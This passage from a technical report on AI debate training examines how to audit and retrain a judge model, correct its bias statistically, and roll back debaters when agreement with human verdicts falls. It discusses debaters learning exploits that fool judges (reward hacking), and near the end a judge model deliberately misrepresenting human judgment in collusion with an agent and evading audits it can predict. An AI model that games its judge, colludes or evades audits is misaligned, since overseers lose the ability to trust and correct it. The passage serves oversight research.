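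Most of this research is about selecting labels for a reward model or a fixed data set. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selects labels during an online reinforcement learning run, which is closer to what debate training requires, but it deals with tasks where a label gives the correct answer.

Disagreement between judge models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three judge models disagree on 8 per cent of debates, and another 5 per cent contain a false citation that fools all three. However large the budget, a developer who shows people only the disputed debates will never find these false citations.

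A reasonable compromise is to spend half the budget on disputed debates and half on random ones. The random half gives 1.28 audits per step, so an exploit present in 5 per cent of debates takes about 46 steps to sample, instead of 23 if the whole budget went to random debates. The developer should calculate the agreement rate from the random half alone, because the models are more likely to be wrong where they disagree.

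### Retraining the judge on new verdicts

Human verdicts collected during the run can also teach the judge about the debaters' newer arguments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested ways of doing this with reward models, which score single answers. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on the newest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model and optimised the language model against it. The labels came from a much larger reward model, not people.

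After a single round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive whether the researchers trained the reward model on all the labels, a sample of them or only the newest. Pooling all the labels worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels, though the gap was smaller with larger models. The largest reward model they trained had only 160 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a modern judge.

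For an imitated judge, these results favour retraining on old and new verdicts together. But a developer who has just discovered an exploit has few examples of it. If the exploit appears in 5 per cent of debates, 59 audits will find about three cases, and three verdicts among 5,000 are unlikely to change the judge much. Once a person has described the exploit, a program can search recent transcripts for more cases. Human verdicts on a hundred of them would cost $1,000.

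*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates the description too. A separate language model searches training outputs for new patterns of reward hacking and writes a penalty for each, adding at most one at a time. The system drops penalties that the trained model no longer triggers. All this runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait. The method needs no human verdicts to spot a pattern, but it can penalise only what a language model flags as hacking.

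A judge repaired in this way may not be safe to reuse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training new systems from scratch with reward functions that feedback had corrected. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, the new systems did almost as well as possible. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used. A developer who uses the same judge to train the next generation of debaters, or to train the current ones for longer, should budget for new audits.

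Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be more likely than repeated reward model updates to prevent reward hacking as models improve, because debate uses the trained model's own growing ability to help the judge. Their experiment kept the judge frozen, so it doesn't compare the two approaches. A developer can also combine both approaches by retraining the model that imitates the judge while a critic argues before it.

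### Correcting the average error

Audits can improve an estimate even if the judge stays as it is. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the newest debater beats an older version. The model gives the newest debater 60 per cent of 10,000 debates. On 400 other debates, the model favours it in 62 per cent and people in 55 per cent. The model is therefore about seven points too generous, and the corrected win rate is 53 per cent. In general,

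*corrected rate = model's rate on many debates + (human rate − model's rate) on the audited debates*

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling such corrections can save. If ρ is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no scores and the true ones, each human label can do the work of at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a model. More machine verdicts can't raise this limit. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, and judging is about as hard as the task, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the saving is at most a factor of two.

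The savings in their tests were often smaller. On multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbots, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. A judge that gave probabilities did somewhat better than one that only chose an answer. In earlier applications of the method, a set of human labels was rarely equivalent to more than one and a half times as many labels.

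Debate could do better, because the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to four. Self-play also helps, since evenly matched debaters each win about half the time. If the judge's errors are balanced between the two sides as well, ρ is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the rate of agreement with people:

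| Agreement with people | Largest possible factor | Unaided human verdicts equivalent to 2,560 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 7,100 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 13,500 |

Without that balance, a judge that agrees with the truth most of the time may not reduce the number of human labels needed. For example, it might approve nearly every answer, whatever its quality.

The correction fixes only the average, but training uses individual verdicts. Deducting seven points from every reward doesn't affect an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question, because each attempt loses the same amount. To change what the debaters learn, the correction has to vary between kinds of debate, for example by deducting more from debates that cite authorities. The developer then needs to know which kinds matter and audit enough of each.

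*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) builds the correction into training. Its method calculates the loss on a large set of machine labels, then adjusts it by how much human labels change the loss on a smaller set. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the method gives more weight to human-labelled examples that are typical of the machine-labelled set. Weighting can't help with arguments that people have never labelled, which are likely to include new exploits.

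Another approach is to correct for how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, if a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers, 20 per cent of wrong ones and 74 per cent overall, then about 77 per cent of the answers are right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate statistical model. Error rates measured once go out of date, just as the judge does, because the debaters keep learning. If they learn to get half of their wrong answers accepted, and the judge still accepts 74 per cent overall, then only 60 per cent are right.

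The reported savings for training a reward model, sixfold and tenfold, are larger than those Dorner and colleagues found for checking a model's performance. If both results carry over to debate, audits will take up a growing share of the human budget as training the judge requires less human work.

### Stopping or rolling back

When agreement falls, the developer can stop the run and return to an earlier version of the debaters. This partly makes up for the lack of a visible stopping point on tasks without an answer key, which Kenton and colleagues identified as a practical problem. For example, the developer could check after every 200 audits, or about 78 steps, and stop if agreement over those audits is below 85 per cent. If the true rate stays at 90 per cent, this rule will stop roughly one run in ten by chance.

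Agreement can also fall because the debates have become harder for people to judge. Second verdicts on the same debates will then also disagree with the first more often, and going back to an earlier version may only discard useful progress. If an exploit persuades people too, the rule never stops the run.

Wolf and colleagues' results favour rolling the language model back to an earlier version over continuing to train it with a repaired judge. Models that continued from an over-optimised version failed to recover, even with a new reward model. Restarting from the original model in every round was most reliable. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights brought steady improvement but didn't close the gap or fix the worst cases.

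At 50 cents a debate, restarting the illustrative run four times would raise its computing cost from $128,000 to $512,000. Going back 117 steps repeats only about 30,000 debates and costs $15,000. The developer can choose which version to go back to by searching old transcripts for the point where the exploit began to spread. The judge needs retraining before the run resumes, because debaters who face the same judge will probably find the same exploit again.

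### The cost after release

Under the 2018 proposal, debate is used only during training, and the released model answers questions without debating. Users may then ask about things that never came up in training, and nobody would be correcting the model's mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore assumes that training continues as long as the system is in use.

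The sketch describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper. Every action it takes is debated, for example on whether it was the right next step, and the developer retrains the agent on the results every *k* steps. A separately trained checker then debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a judge approves one false paper in ten and the errors are independent, three checks let through one in a thousand, but repeating the check doesn't reduce systematic errors.

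Over *T* decisions, the sketch suggests a limit on the total harm that is proportional to

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

where ρ is now the most harm a single decision can do and ε′ is the share of mistakes that debate training leaves. If the number of decisions quadruples, the part with √*T* doubles and the part with ε′ quadruples. Retraining more often reduces *k* but not ε′, which includes mistakes caused by the judge's systematic errors.

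A simulated human judge decides these debates, so people don't have to read them all. But the company's research questions and the agent will change, so someone has to keep checking the judge. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, auditing 1 per cent of them at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours and cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is more than the $2.56 million it would cost to have people judge the entire illustrative training run.

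Auditing one action in a thousand reduces the bill to $365,000 a year. At that rate, an exploit present in 1 per cent of actions takes about three days to sample, by which time the agent will have used it around 3,000 times. The sketch allows some delay because it covers only low-stakes uses, in which a few bad decisions can do little damage.

The sketch also considers a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. It proposes testing whether the judge could deceive in this way, but leaves open whether those tests could rule this out for a highly capable model. Random human audits offer some protection as long as the judge can't tell which debates people will check. Audits and retraining would not be enough where a single action could be catastrophic, because both come after the action.
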